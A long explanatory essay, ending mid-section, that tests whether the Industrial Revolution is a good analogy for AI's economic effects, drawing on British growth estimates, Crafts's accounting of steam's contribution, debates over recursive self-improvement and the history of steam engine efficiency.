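# Is the Industrial Revolution a valid analogy for AI-driven economic change?

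## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift, from about 1760 to 1850, to machine production, coal power and sustained growth in income per head. When it began, most spinners and weavers worked by hand, and mills ran on water, wind or animals. By 1850, steam engines drove factories and railways. Other countries followed, and historians call the gap that opened between the industrialized countries and the rest of the world the Great Divergence.

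AI-driven economic change means the change in output, jobs and wages that results when firms and households hand work to artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that write text and computer programs and carry out long tasks on their own. Economists, officials and AI companies often compare this change to the Industrial Revolution. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the earlier episode and considers whether the countries that lead in AI will pull ahead of others as the first industrial nations did.

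Some people find the history of the Industrial Revolution reassuring, because change came slowly, growth settled down and workers gained in the end. Others take it as a warning, because growth sped up many times over and could do so again. A third group rejects the comparison because AI may be able to improve itself, which steam engines could not do. Much of this disagreement arises because people treat the comparison as a single claim. It contains several, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

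### Measuring growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP per head is GDP divided by the population. If output and population both rise by 1 percent a year, the economy grows but the average person gets no richer. The distinction matters for industrialising Britain because its population rose quickly.

Productivity is output relative to inputs. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity rises when a country gets more output from the same labour, capital (machines and buildings) and land. Its growth is the part of output growth that increases in those inputs cannot explain. Economists use growth accounting to divide measured growth among its sources, which lets them estimate the share that came from a single technology such as steam.

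A general-purpose technology has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. Steam power, electricity and computing all qualify as general-purpose technologies, and Kishtainy thinks AI probably does too.

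A quantity grows exponentially if its percentage growth rate stays constant, and hyperbolically if that rate rises as the quantity grows. Suppose two economies each produce 100 units a year and grow at 2 percent. One keeps growing at 2 percent forever. The other's growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles, reaching 4 percent at 200 units and 8 percent at 400.

| Output reaches | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
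|---|---|---|
| 200 | year 35 | year 25 |
| 400 | year 69 | year 37.5 |
| 800 | year 104 | year 44 |
| 1,600 | year 139 | year 47 |

Each doubling in the hyperbolic economy takes half as long as the one before, so mathematically its output becomes infinite in year 50. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some limit must slow growth before then. After ten years, though, the two economies' outputs are 122 and 125, a difference that errors in historical statistics could easily hide.

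Explosive growth is at least about ten times faster than today's, and is often put at 20 to 30 percent a year. It could be exponential at a very high rate, or hyperbolic, meaning that the rate itself keeps rising. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth reaches 45 percent a year once AI can do every human task. In the model, machines then replace workers, so the supply of labour no longer limits output.

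### Five claims in one comparison

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution contains at least five claims that evidence can test:

1. Delay: a major technology takes decades to show in a country's output.
2. Size: its total effect is large.
3. Settling: its contribution fades, and growth settles at a steady rate.
4. Wages: workers lose at first and gain later.
5. Acceleration: growth has sped up many times over before, so it can again.

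Those who expect gradual change rely on delay and settling. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830. Kishtainy gives two reasons for the delay. The industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy, and getting the full benefit meant moving workers into factories. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, reviews the record from steam to silicon and expects AI's effects to be "slower, messier, and far more uneven" than its promoters promise. But Kishtainy also writes that computing brought gains faster than steam had, and that AI will probably bring them faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. If the wait shortens with each technology, steam's delay is a poor guide to how long AI's will last.

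Those who expect explosive growth rely on acceleration. A forecaster in 1750 who projected forward the growth rate of the previous few centuries would have missed the much faster growth that followed, and on this view a forecaster who projects 2 percent a year from the last century could make the same mistake. Hanson has argued on both sides. In his blog post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, he uses the delay claim against predictions of a sudden impact. His 45 percent figure applies to AI that can do everything people do. The two positions are compatible, and which one applies depends on how much human work AI can take over.

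Many people who disagree about how fast AI will change the economy agree about the size of the change. Size is also central to the best-known recent use of the comparison, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), whose signatories wrote that AI could bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, organised the statement and released it on 13 July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later the list was approaching 2,000 names and ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

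In that sentence, the analogy holds for the size of the change but not for the delay. Korinek explained in the release that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The statement doesn't address whether growth would later settle. Signing it doesn't amount to making a forecast, since the text describes only what AI "may" and "could" do. Daron Acemoglu signed, although the Council of Economic Advisers lists his 2024 estimate as a gain of 0.9 to 1.6 percent in the level of US GDP over ten years, close to the bottom of its range.

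The wages claim can reassure or alarm, depending on which half a speaker stresses. Critics of AI companies point to Engels' pause, the decades from roughly 1790 to 1840 when, on the usual account, British output per worker rose while real wages barely did. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputes this history in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) and complains that activists use it to slow AI down.

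### Two meanings of settling

The settling claim combines two developments, either of which can happen without the other. A technology's contribution to growth can fade once it has spread. When every mill that could use a steam engine has one, for example, installing more adds little. An economy's growth rate can also steady after speeding up and stay near one value for decades.

Suppose steam adds half a percentage point a year to a country's growth for forty years and then stops contributing. If electricity arrives in time to add the same half point, the country's growth rate stays the same. If nothing replaces steam, growth falls. Growth accounting can detect the fading of one technology, but only long series of GDP per head can show whether growth in the whole economy has steadied. A steady growth rate after industrialisation is still far above the near-stagnation that came before.

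The same split applies to AI. Its contribution might fade as steam's did, while some later technology keeps growth high. Or AI might keep improving for so long, and in so many uses, that its contribution does not fade within any period forecasters care about.

### Recursive self-improvement, weak and strict

The main reason people give for rejecting the comparison is that AI systems might do the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. With the steam engine, engineers had to think of each improvement themselves.

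Recursive self-improvement has a weak sense and a strict one. In the weak sense, a technology helps to improve itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this could describe almost any technology in human history. Steam engines drove machine tools that cut parts for better steam engines, and engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. In the strict sense, the technology's improvement is fully automated. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, defines the term as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic said AI had not reached that point.

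People switch between the two definitions in public debate. A note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply the term whenever AI's abilities feed back into improving AI. It lists Nathan Lambert as someone who reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, defines the term broadly and treats full autonomy as the case most likely to become explosive.

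AI already improves itself in the weak sense, but so did steam, and steam did not set off a runaway process. No earlier technology improved itself in the strict sense, so the Industrial Revolution offers no example of what would follow if AI did.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that even fully automated AI research could slow down if each improvement made the next one harder to find, or if computing power ran short. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Roughly, this happens when a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI's algorithms raises the pace of further gains by more than 1 percent.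 Human researchers could remain part of such a process, as long as it did not need a growing number of them.

Anthropic also describes a future in which the steep trends in AI turn out to be S-curves, which rise fast and then flatten. AI progress would then stall, much as improvements to a mature engine design do. The company thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures had begun to level off. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

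### What would make the analogy valid

An argument from analogy starts from accepted similarities between two things and infers a further one. Such arguments never give certainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes their support as a matter of degree. Without further restrictions, the method would justify far too many conclusions, a long-standing complaint that John Norton takes up in *The Material Theory of Induction*. For example, steam engines and AI both use a lot of energy, and early steam engines clustered around coal mines. But we can't infer that AI companies will move to the coalfields, because cheap electricity transmission has removed the need to be near the fuel.

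Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones. Calling AI a steam engine for the mind is a conceptual analogy, which may help us think about AI but doesn't predict anything. The five claims are predictions, and a prediction carries over from one case to another only if the same causes operate in both, however similar the cases look.

Kishtainy attributes the delay to the small share of industry that used steam and the need to reorganise work around it. The first cause is weaker for AI, which runs on computers and networks that firms already own. But the number of AI users doesn't show whether firms must still redesign their work before they benefit from it. Wages recovered in part because new technology created new tasks for people, such as those of telephone operators and machine technicians. Workers displaced by AI can expect the same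 only if AI leaves tasks that people do better or more cheaply. The acceleration claim also needs a cause, because a past acceleration is no reason to expect another unless whatever caused it is present in AI.

There is also only one Industrial Revolution. Belgium, Germany and the United States industrialised later, partly by copying British machines, so they are not independent cases. With a single case, it is hard to tell whether steam's benefits took so long to arrive because of the technology itself or because of conditions in Britain at the time, such as poor roads and scarce schooling.

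In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) recommends studying more episodes, though he grants that it is odd to consult history about something that has never happened. He warns against relying on one favourite example, electrification, whose benefits took a long time to appear. He gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and to the boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early. These cases turned out differently, so including them widens the range of plausible outcomes for AI. They are also mainly evidence about delay and settling. The only other candidate that commentators regularly name for acceleration on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is the beginning of farming.

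### Objections to the choice of parallel

In *Against historic normalization*, number 477 of his Chartbook newsletter, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) criticises the habit of responding to uncertainty by turning to history. He argues that people come away with a story whose unspoken ending is comforting, such as the defeat of fascism or the powers' management of the nuclear arms race. He thinks this makes them underestimate how new their situation is. His main target is the parallel between AI and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. His criticism also applies to the gradualist use of the Industrial Revolution, since everyone knows that Britain ended up rich, though a comforting comparison may still be correct. It fits the acceleration claim poorly, because people often cite that claim to alarm.

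Others also argue from history but add to or replace the Industrial Revolution parallel. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses the Industrial Revolution only for questions of productivity and the reorganisation of work, nuclear technology for risk, and the history of computing for continuity. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare AI to written language instead of steam. They argue that steam multiplied muscle power, whereas writing let people store thought outside the head and build on what others knew. They say AI goes further than writing because it can produce ideas as well as store them. They add that AI spreads far faster than steam did, citing ChatGPT, which passed 100 million users within about two months.

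The proposal identifies a real difference in what the two technologies do, but it is less useful for forecasting growth. In Fang and colleagues' equations, AI multiplies a person's mental capacity and effort by fixed amounts. This raises output only once, because better AI never helps to develop AI further. Writing took thousands of years to reach most people, and the societies that first adopted it left no GDP figures to check a prediction against.

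## How fast Britain grew and how much steam contributed

Britain had no official national accounts during the Industrial Revolution, so every growth rate for the period is a later reconstruction. Historians have revised those rates downwards since the 1960s. The revisions matter for the comparison with AI because a fast British take-off would support expectations of a sudden jump in growth, while a slow one would support expectations of decades of delay.

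### How historians reconstruct output

Historians can measure economic growth from incomes, by estimating the country's total earnings each year and dividing by a price index to remove inflation. They can also measure it from production, by combining records of the output of coal, cloth, grain and iron into an index that weights each industry by its share of the economy.

Small errors in either method change the result a lot. If money incomes rise by 50 percent over thirty years and the price index falls by 20 percent, real output appears to grow 2.1 percent a year. If prices actually fell by only 10 percent, the true rate is 1.7 percent. The choice of weights has a similarly large effect. If cotton output grows 7 percent a year and everything else grows 1 percent, total growth is 1.6 percent when cotton has a weight of one tenth and 2.2 percent when it has a weight of one fifth.

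Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962) estimated growth from money incomes in a few benchmark years. It converted them to real terms with a price index that Crafts judges unsuitable in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019). Charles Feinstein relied on their work for his 1981 growth accounts, in which total output grew 1.1 percent a year from 1761 to 1800 and 2.7 percent a year from 1801 to 1830. Growth in output per worker rose from 0.3 to 1.3 percent a year. On these figures, growth accelerated sharply within a generation of the famous inventions.

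In the 1980s Crafts and C. Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth. Harley argued that earlier indices of industrial production gave too much weight to fast-growing industries such as cotton, when most of the economy was still traditional. In Crafts's 1995 growth accounts, total GDP grew 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7 percent from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4 percent from 1831 to 1873. Slower growth also implied that Britain was richer at the start. Output per head that grew 1 percent a year for seventy years would have started at half its final level, compared with about three quarters if it grew 0.4 percent a year.

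In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors re-estimated British GDP from the production side, going back to 1270. They broadly confirmed Crafts and Harley's slower growth rates, and found slightly slower growth still for the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Crafts's 2019 growth accounts use the Broadberry series for the years before 1855.

| Growth, percent a year | Total GDP | Hours worked | GDP per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
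|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.68 |

Before 1830, most of Britain's GDP growth came from an increase in total hours worked, largely because the population grew. Output per hour did not grow between 1760 and 1780, the period in which James Watt patented his steam engine and Richard Arkwright his water-powered spinning frame.

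Growth in GDP per head was also slow. Figures in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) imply rates of about 0.2 percent a year for 1760–1800, 0.5 percent for 1800–30 and 1.1 percent for 1830–60. Income per head takes about 350 years to double at 0.2 percent a year and about 63 years at 1.1 percent.

One reason for the slow averages is that the new machines touched only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4 percent of British workers, according to figures that Crafts (2020) cites in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts concludes that output per industrial worker grew faster than he and others had believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. The estimate rose because historians now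 think that industry already employed more people in the middle of the eighteenth century than they used to assume, so fewer workers moved into it later.

### How undramatic the annual figures were

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026) that Britain's total GDP grew 2.3 percent a year in its best years, when Charles Dickens and Karl Marx were writing in London. He puts average US growth from 2000 to 2025 at 2.2 percent a year. A forecaster who expects AI to bring the annual growth rates of the Industrial Revolution is therefore predicting growth close to what the United States already has. Explosive growth would be about ten times faster than anything Britain achieved.

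Rinehart's figures are for total GDP. In Britain between 1830 and 1860, population growth supplied about half of the 2.3 percent.

The rates look much more impressive when compared with earlier growth. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts growth in UK GDP per head at about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913. The growth rate rose roughly fifteenfold, but this took about two centuries. Income per head rose by about a third in total over the four centuries to 1652, compared with about 90 percent over the 63 years to 1913.

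### When productivity began to rise

GDP per head can rise without any improvement in how people work. After the Black Death of 1348, the survivors had more land each and earned more, although nobody had learned to farm better. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, separating productivity gains from the effects of population change. They relied mainly on population and the real wages of unskilled building workers, which they consider among the best measured economic series over so long a period.

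In their simplest model, people produce output with labour and a fixed amount of land, and employers pay a worker what that worker adds to output. It follows that

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how sharply wages fall when more people work the same land. Once α is known, productivity is whatever part of the wage the population doesn't explain. The Black Death gave the three economists a way to find α, because it cut the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, when a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. The result was 0.70, so a 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent.

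Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and real wages rose a great deal. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until in 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had barely changed, since higher productivity would have raised wages for the same number of people. During the seventeenth century, England began to support more people at higher wages than the earlier relationship between population and wages allowed.

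In a fuller model, which adds capital and lets population respond to income, Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 (roughly 0.2 percent a year), and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860 (roughly 0.5 percent a year). On these estimates, productivity growth began well over a century before Watt's engine. The starting date is uncertain, however. In the simple model, 1600 is the most likely date, but there is a 27 percent chance that the change came after 1680. They also fixed the date of the second change at 1810 in advance, so their results measure how much productivity growth sped up in the early nineteenth century, but not when it did so.

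The 5 percent figure depends heavily on how important land is assumed to be to production. When the three economists assumed that land stayed as important as it had been in the Middle Ages, their estimate for the early nineteenth century rose to 16 percent a decade. They rejected that assumption because, in their model, it means rents should rise in step with total output, and rents rose only modestly after 1760 even though the number of workers and the stock of capital grew very fast. They infer that the gain in output from an extra 1 percent of land fell by almost half, from 0.54 percent before 1760 to 0.29 percent by 1860.

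Coal is their main explanation. In 1700 about half of the energy used in England and Wales came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which need land to grow food, fodder or trees. By 1850 total energy use was eleven times higher and coal supplied 92 percent of it. Coal eased the limit that scarce land had placed on the economy, much as machines would ease the limit set by scarce labour in Hanson's model of AI.

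The three acknowledge that whether this change counts as productivity growth depends on how detailed the model is. A simple model attributes everything to productivity and gets 16 percent or more a decade. Their detailed model attributes much of that to structural change, which leaves 5 percent for productivity. The switch to coal was itself a technological change, so the lower figure is not evidence that technology mattered little.

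Their approach also assumes that wages tracked what workers added to output, which is doubtful for a period when employers often had power over workers. A constant gap between the two would not distort the estimates, and a slowly closing one would distort them only a little. Allowing for changes in the number of days people worked raises the two growth rates to 3 and 6 percent a decade. In Gregory Clark's careful but very different series, built from wages, rents and returns on capital, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the difference to an error in the better-known version of Clark's series.

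### How Crafts measured steam's contribution

None of these figures isolates steam's contribution. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses growth accounting to estimate how much of the growth in British output per worker came from steam. It covers stationary engines, which pumped water out of mines and drove mills, and railways, which then ran entirely on steam. For each, it adds the contribution from more capital to the contribution from better technology.

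He calculated the contribution of more engines by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that engines earned for their owners. The reasoning is that in a competitive market a machine earns roughly what it adds to output. If engines earn 1 percent of national income, then 10 percent more engines raise output by about 0.1 percent.

To calculate the contribution of better engines, he looked at the annual cost of one horsepower, including coal, labour and the engine itself. When that cost falls, the economy gets the same power from fewer resources. He multiplied the saving per horsepower by the number of horsepower in use to get the saving for the whole country, which he expressed as a share of GDP.

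His figures for stationary engines between 1870 and 1910 show how this works:

1. Horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year, and engines earned 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year from having more engines.
2. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in the prices of 1900, a saving of £3.9.
3. British firms had 9.659 million steam horsepower at the end of the period, so the total saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP.
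4. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 points a year from having better engines.
5. Together, stationary engines added 0.14 points a year.

Railways added another 0.07 points, which brings steam's total for the period to 0.21. The same steps give these results for the earlier periods:

| Period | Growth of steam horsepower per worker (% a year) | Engines' share of national income (%) | Contribution of engines (points a year) | Contribution of railways (points a year) | Total (points a year) |
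|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, as fast as it did after 1870. It contributed very little to economic growth in the earlier period because engines earned only 0.4 percent of national income. Water wheels still supplied as much power as steam in 1830. Crafts also assumed that engines did not improve between 1800 and 1830, because the evidence is thin and conflicting. He considered rates of improvement from −0.6 to 1.2 percent a year and found that none of them would change his main conclusions. G. N. von Tunzelmann had earlier estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been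 only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never invented his engine.

Steam's contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent of 1769. Railways accounted for most of that peak. By 1870 Britain had built most of the lines it needed, and railway capital per worker then grew only 0.4 percent a year, down from 5.9 percent. The contribution of stationary engines kept rising slightly. In 2020 Crafts gave higher totals, 0.41 for 1850–1870 and 0.31 for the period after 1870, taken from the 2004 journal version of the study. With those figures, the contribution still peaks between 1850 and 1870 but declines less sharply afterward.

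The decline in steam's contribution explains little of the slowdown in the whole economy. Growth in output per hour fell from 2.06 to 1.06 percent a year after 1873, while steam's contribution fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. Crafts rejects the view of some economists that a gap between the age of steam and the age of electricity caused a late Victorian slowdown. He found that in industry, where the stationary engines were, the contribution from installing more of them nearly doubled after 1870.

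### Electricity and computing

In his 2001 paper, Crafts compared steam in Britain with electricity and information technology in the United States, using methods as similar as the data allowed. The paper's steam figures are an earlier version of the ones above.

| Technology | Period | Contribution (points a year) | Share of growth in GDP per head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4 |
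| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47 |
| Information technology, US | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30 |
| Information technology, US | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55 |
| Information technology, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56 |

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. Even before 1995, computing added more to growth each year than steam ever had.

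The reason is mostly that the stock of computers grew so fast. Between 1974 and 1990, computer hardware earned about 1 percent of American income, a slightly smaller share than steam engines earned in Britain between 1850 and 1870. But the stock of hardware grew almost 29 percent a year, against about 5 percent for steam horsepower per worker. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement of computer chips. AI's contribution through capital can be calculated the same way. If AI systems earned 1 percent of national income and the stock of them grew 50 percent a year, they would add half a percentage point to annual growth.

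The comparison somewhat favours computing. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that is twice as fast at the same price counts as a price cut. Nobody has comparable prices for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution before 1995 would still be much larger than steam's, but about the same as electricity's in 1899–1929.

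The electricity figures also include gains from reorganizing production, which the steam figures leave out. When American factories replaced a central steam engine with a separate electric motor on each machine, managers could rearrange the building around the flow of work. Crafts credits electricity with about 0.7 points a year from such gains in the 1920s, and without them its contribution would have been about 0.3 points. To test how much similar gains could add to steam's contribution, he credited steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which comes to 0.22 points a year. Even with this far too generous assumption, steam's total for 1830–60 is only 0.48 points, below computing's 0.69.

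The delay was also shorter for electricity than for steam. Electricity gave its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, whereas Crafts (2003) puts steam's delay at about 80 years. He attributes the longer delay to the weak science of Watt's day, which kept engines inefficient and their share of the capital stock small.

### What the estimates leave out

All the British figures rest on uncertain prices and hours. Crafts describes the data on hours worked as not very reliable, and one alternative series would make output per hour fall between 1760 and 1800. Economists can also check productivity using incomes, because everything a country produces ends up as somebody's wage, profit or rent. If the same workers, machines and land earn more after inflation, they must be producing more. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution*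 applies this method to 1770–1860 with independent sources and also finds slow growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800. Crafts's own estimates of total factor productivity growth for 1800–30 range from 0.19 percent a year, in his 2019 paper, to 0.54 percent, which he calculated from pay in 2020. Even the higher estimate is less than half the 1.3 percent in Feinstein's 1981 accounts.

New goods are harder to account for, because a price index compares what the same thing cost in two years, and in 1820 nobody could buy a railway journey across England. Historians can compare a train fare with a stagecoach fare, but that leaves out much of what passengers gained from the speed, and everything the trip was worth to people who could never have made it by coach. National accounts therefore probably understate how much better off the new technologies made people, and the same problem affects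 electric light, computers and AI.

Growth accounting also leaves out steam's indirect effects. Waterpower was cheap, but it tied factories to places with suitable rivers. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg study how the Corliss engine, an efficient American design of the later nineteenth century, helped move industry to cities in the United States. Firms that cluster in cities can share suppliers and skilled workers. Steamships cut the cost of foreign trade, which let countries specialise. Crafts accepts that these effects may have been large but points out that they came mostly after 1850. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Before then, canals had already allowed cities such as Manchester and Birmingham to grow, and inventors had designed the major textile machines for other kinds of power. Adding the indirect effects would therefore raise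 steam's total contribution and strengthen the finding that it came late.

Bouscasse and colleagues give the steam engine much of the credit for freeing production from land. Crafts's method, which gives steam a small share of growth, does not count that effect. But coal use in England and Wales almost quintupled between 1700 and 1800, when steam engines were still few. Much of that early coal heated homes and furnaces, so coal could have been reducing production's dependence on land well before steam engines mattered much to growth.

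Growth accounting also credits railways with the full return on the money invested in them, without subtracting what that money would have earned in canals or elsewhere. In this respect, the estimates overstate what Britain would have lost without steam.

The largest omission from estimates of growth and steam's contribution may be invention itself. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered most for the "invention of a new method of invention", not for rapid short-run productivity growth. Patent records fit this view. Inventors had taken out half of the most important British patents of 1702–1841 by 1794, but half of all patents from those years came after 1823. Small improvements continued for decades after the breakthroughs, whereas earlier bursts of invention had stopped.

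## How the steam engine improved, spread and reached its limits

Engineers improved the steam engine for about two centuries, aided by the engines already in use. This feedback worked through coal, metalworking, transport and science, but it never led to runaway improvement.

### Steam's feedback loops

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of coal mines, but it burned so much fuel that few people used it anywhere else. *What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*, a summary of work by the economic historian Robert Allen, notes that Belgium had the most engines after Britain because it had the largest coal industry on the Continent. Pumping let miners reach deeper seams, so coal stayed affordable as the shallow seams ran out, and the extra coal fuelled more engines.

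Engines also depended on accurate metalworking, because steam leaked past the piston if the cylinder was not quite round. James Watt turned to John and William Wilkinson, who made cannon and could bore iron precisely. Watt's improved engine used a quarter of the coal that Newcomen's had, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Steam Engine in the British Industrial Revolution*. Steam engines later drove the boring mills and lathes that shaped the parts of new engines.

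Railways carried coal and iron to the people who built and ran engines. Crafts's figures imply that the real cost of rail transport fell about 1.9 percent a year between 1830 and 1850, then 3.5 percent a year until 1870, which halved it in those twenty years. Users of coal and iron gained less than these figures suggest where canals already carried heavy goods cheaply.

Steam engines also gave scientists something to measure and explain. In 1796 John Southern, who worked for Watt, fixed a pencil to a pressure gauge so that a running engine drew a diagram of the pressure in its cylinder. In 1834 the French engineer Émile Clapeyron showed that the area inside this diagram corresponds to the work the engine does. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) follows this research to the theory of heat that engineers began to apply in the 1850s. This feedback loop took about sixty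 years to complete. Of all steam's loops, it most resembles AI research, because a better theory can improve every later design.

### Two centuries of fuel savings

Engineers measured fuel efficiency by the coal an engine burned to deliver one horsepower for one hour. Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, estimates that this fell from 45 pounds to 2 in total. Crafts starts later, with 30 pounds for the Newcomen engines in use just before Watt.

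| Engine | Approximate date | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen | 1712 | 45 |
| Later Newcomen | 1760s | 30 |
| Watt | 1770s | 12.5 |
| Good Cornish pumping engine | 1838 | under 4.2 |
| Ordinary high-pressure engine | 1850 | 5 |
| Triple-expansion ship's engine | 1890 | 1.5 |
| Very high-pressure mill engine | 1907 | 2 |

The coal needed for a given amount of work fell from 45 pounds in 1712 to 2 pounds in 1907, so the work done per pound rose by an average of 1.6 percent a year, doubling about every 43 years. The best engines improved slightly faster, by an average of about 2 percent a year. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* gives the share of the fuel's energy that they turned into useful work as 0.5 percent for Newcomen's engine, 2 to 3 percent for Watt's and 25 percent by the early twentieth century.

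Mine owners in Cornwall had a strong reason to save fuel because their coal came by sea from Wales. In 1811 they began to pay for *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly publication that listed the design and performance of the county's pumping engines. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how engineers used it to compare results, copy the best features and try small changes. They also largely stopped taking out patents. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 percent before 1813 to 0.9 percent over the next forty years. Efficiency rose quickly until about 1846, then further gains became harder to find.

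No theory of the time could explain why high-pressure steam saved so much fuel, and many engineers outside Cornwall refused to believe that it did. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated that no steam engine could lift more than 44 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal. With a Cornish bushel weighing 94 pounds, that limit is equivalent to about 4.2 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Cornish engines were reported to do better, and Palmer concluded that these reports contradicted the laws of nature. But the engines did exceed his limit, which he had based on a mistaken theory of heat.

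In 1884, Charles Parsons tested his first steam turbine, in which steam spins a set of blades instead of pushing a piston. Turbines became the standard way to drive generators in large power stations after 1900, according to Invention & Technology's *Engine-Driven Dynamo*. Today's best power stations, which combine gas and steam turbines, exceed 60 percent efficiency. Efficiency took most of the twentieth century to rise from 25 to 60 percent, growing by an average of about 1 percent a year.

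### The thermodynamic ceiling

The correct limit came from Sadi Carnot, a French officer who published a short book on heat engines in 1824. He compared an engine to a water wheel. Water does work by falling from a higher level to a lower one, and heat does work by passing from something hot to something cold. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid, which was wrong, but his conclusion survived when physicists rebuilt the theory around 1850. In modern form it says that

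maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

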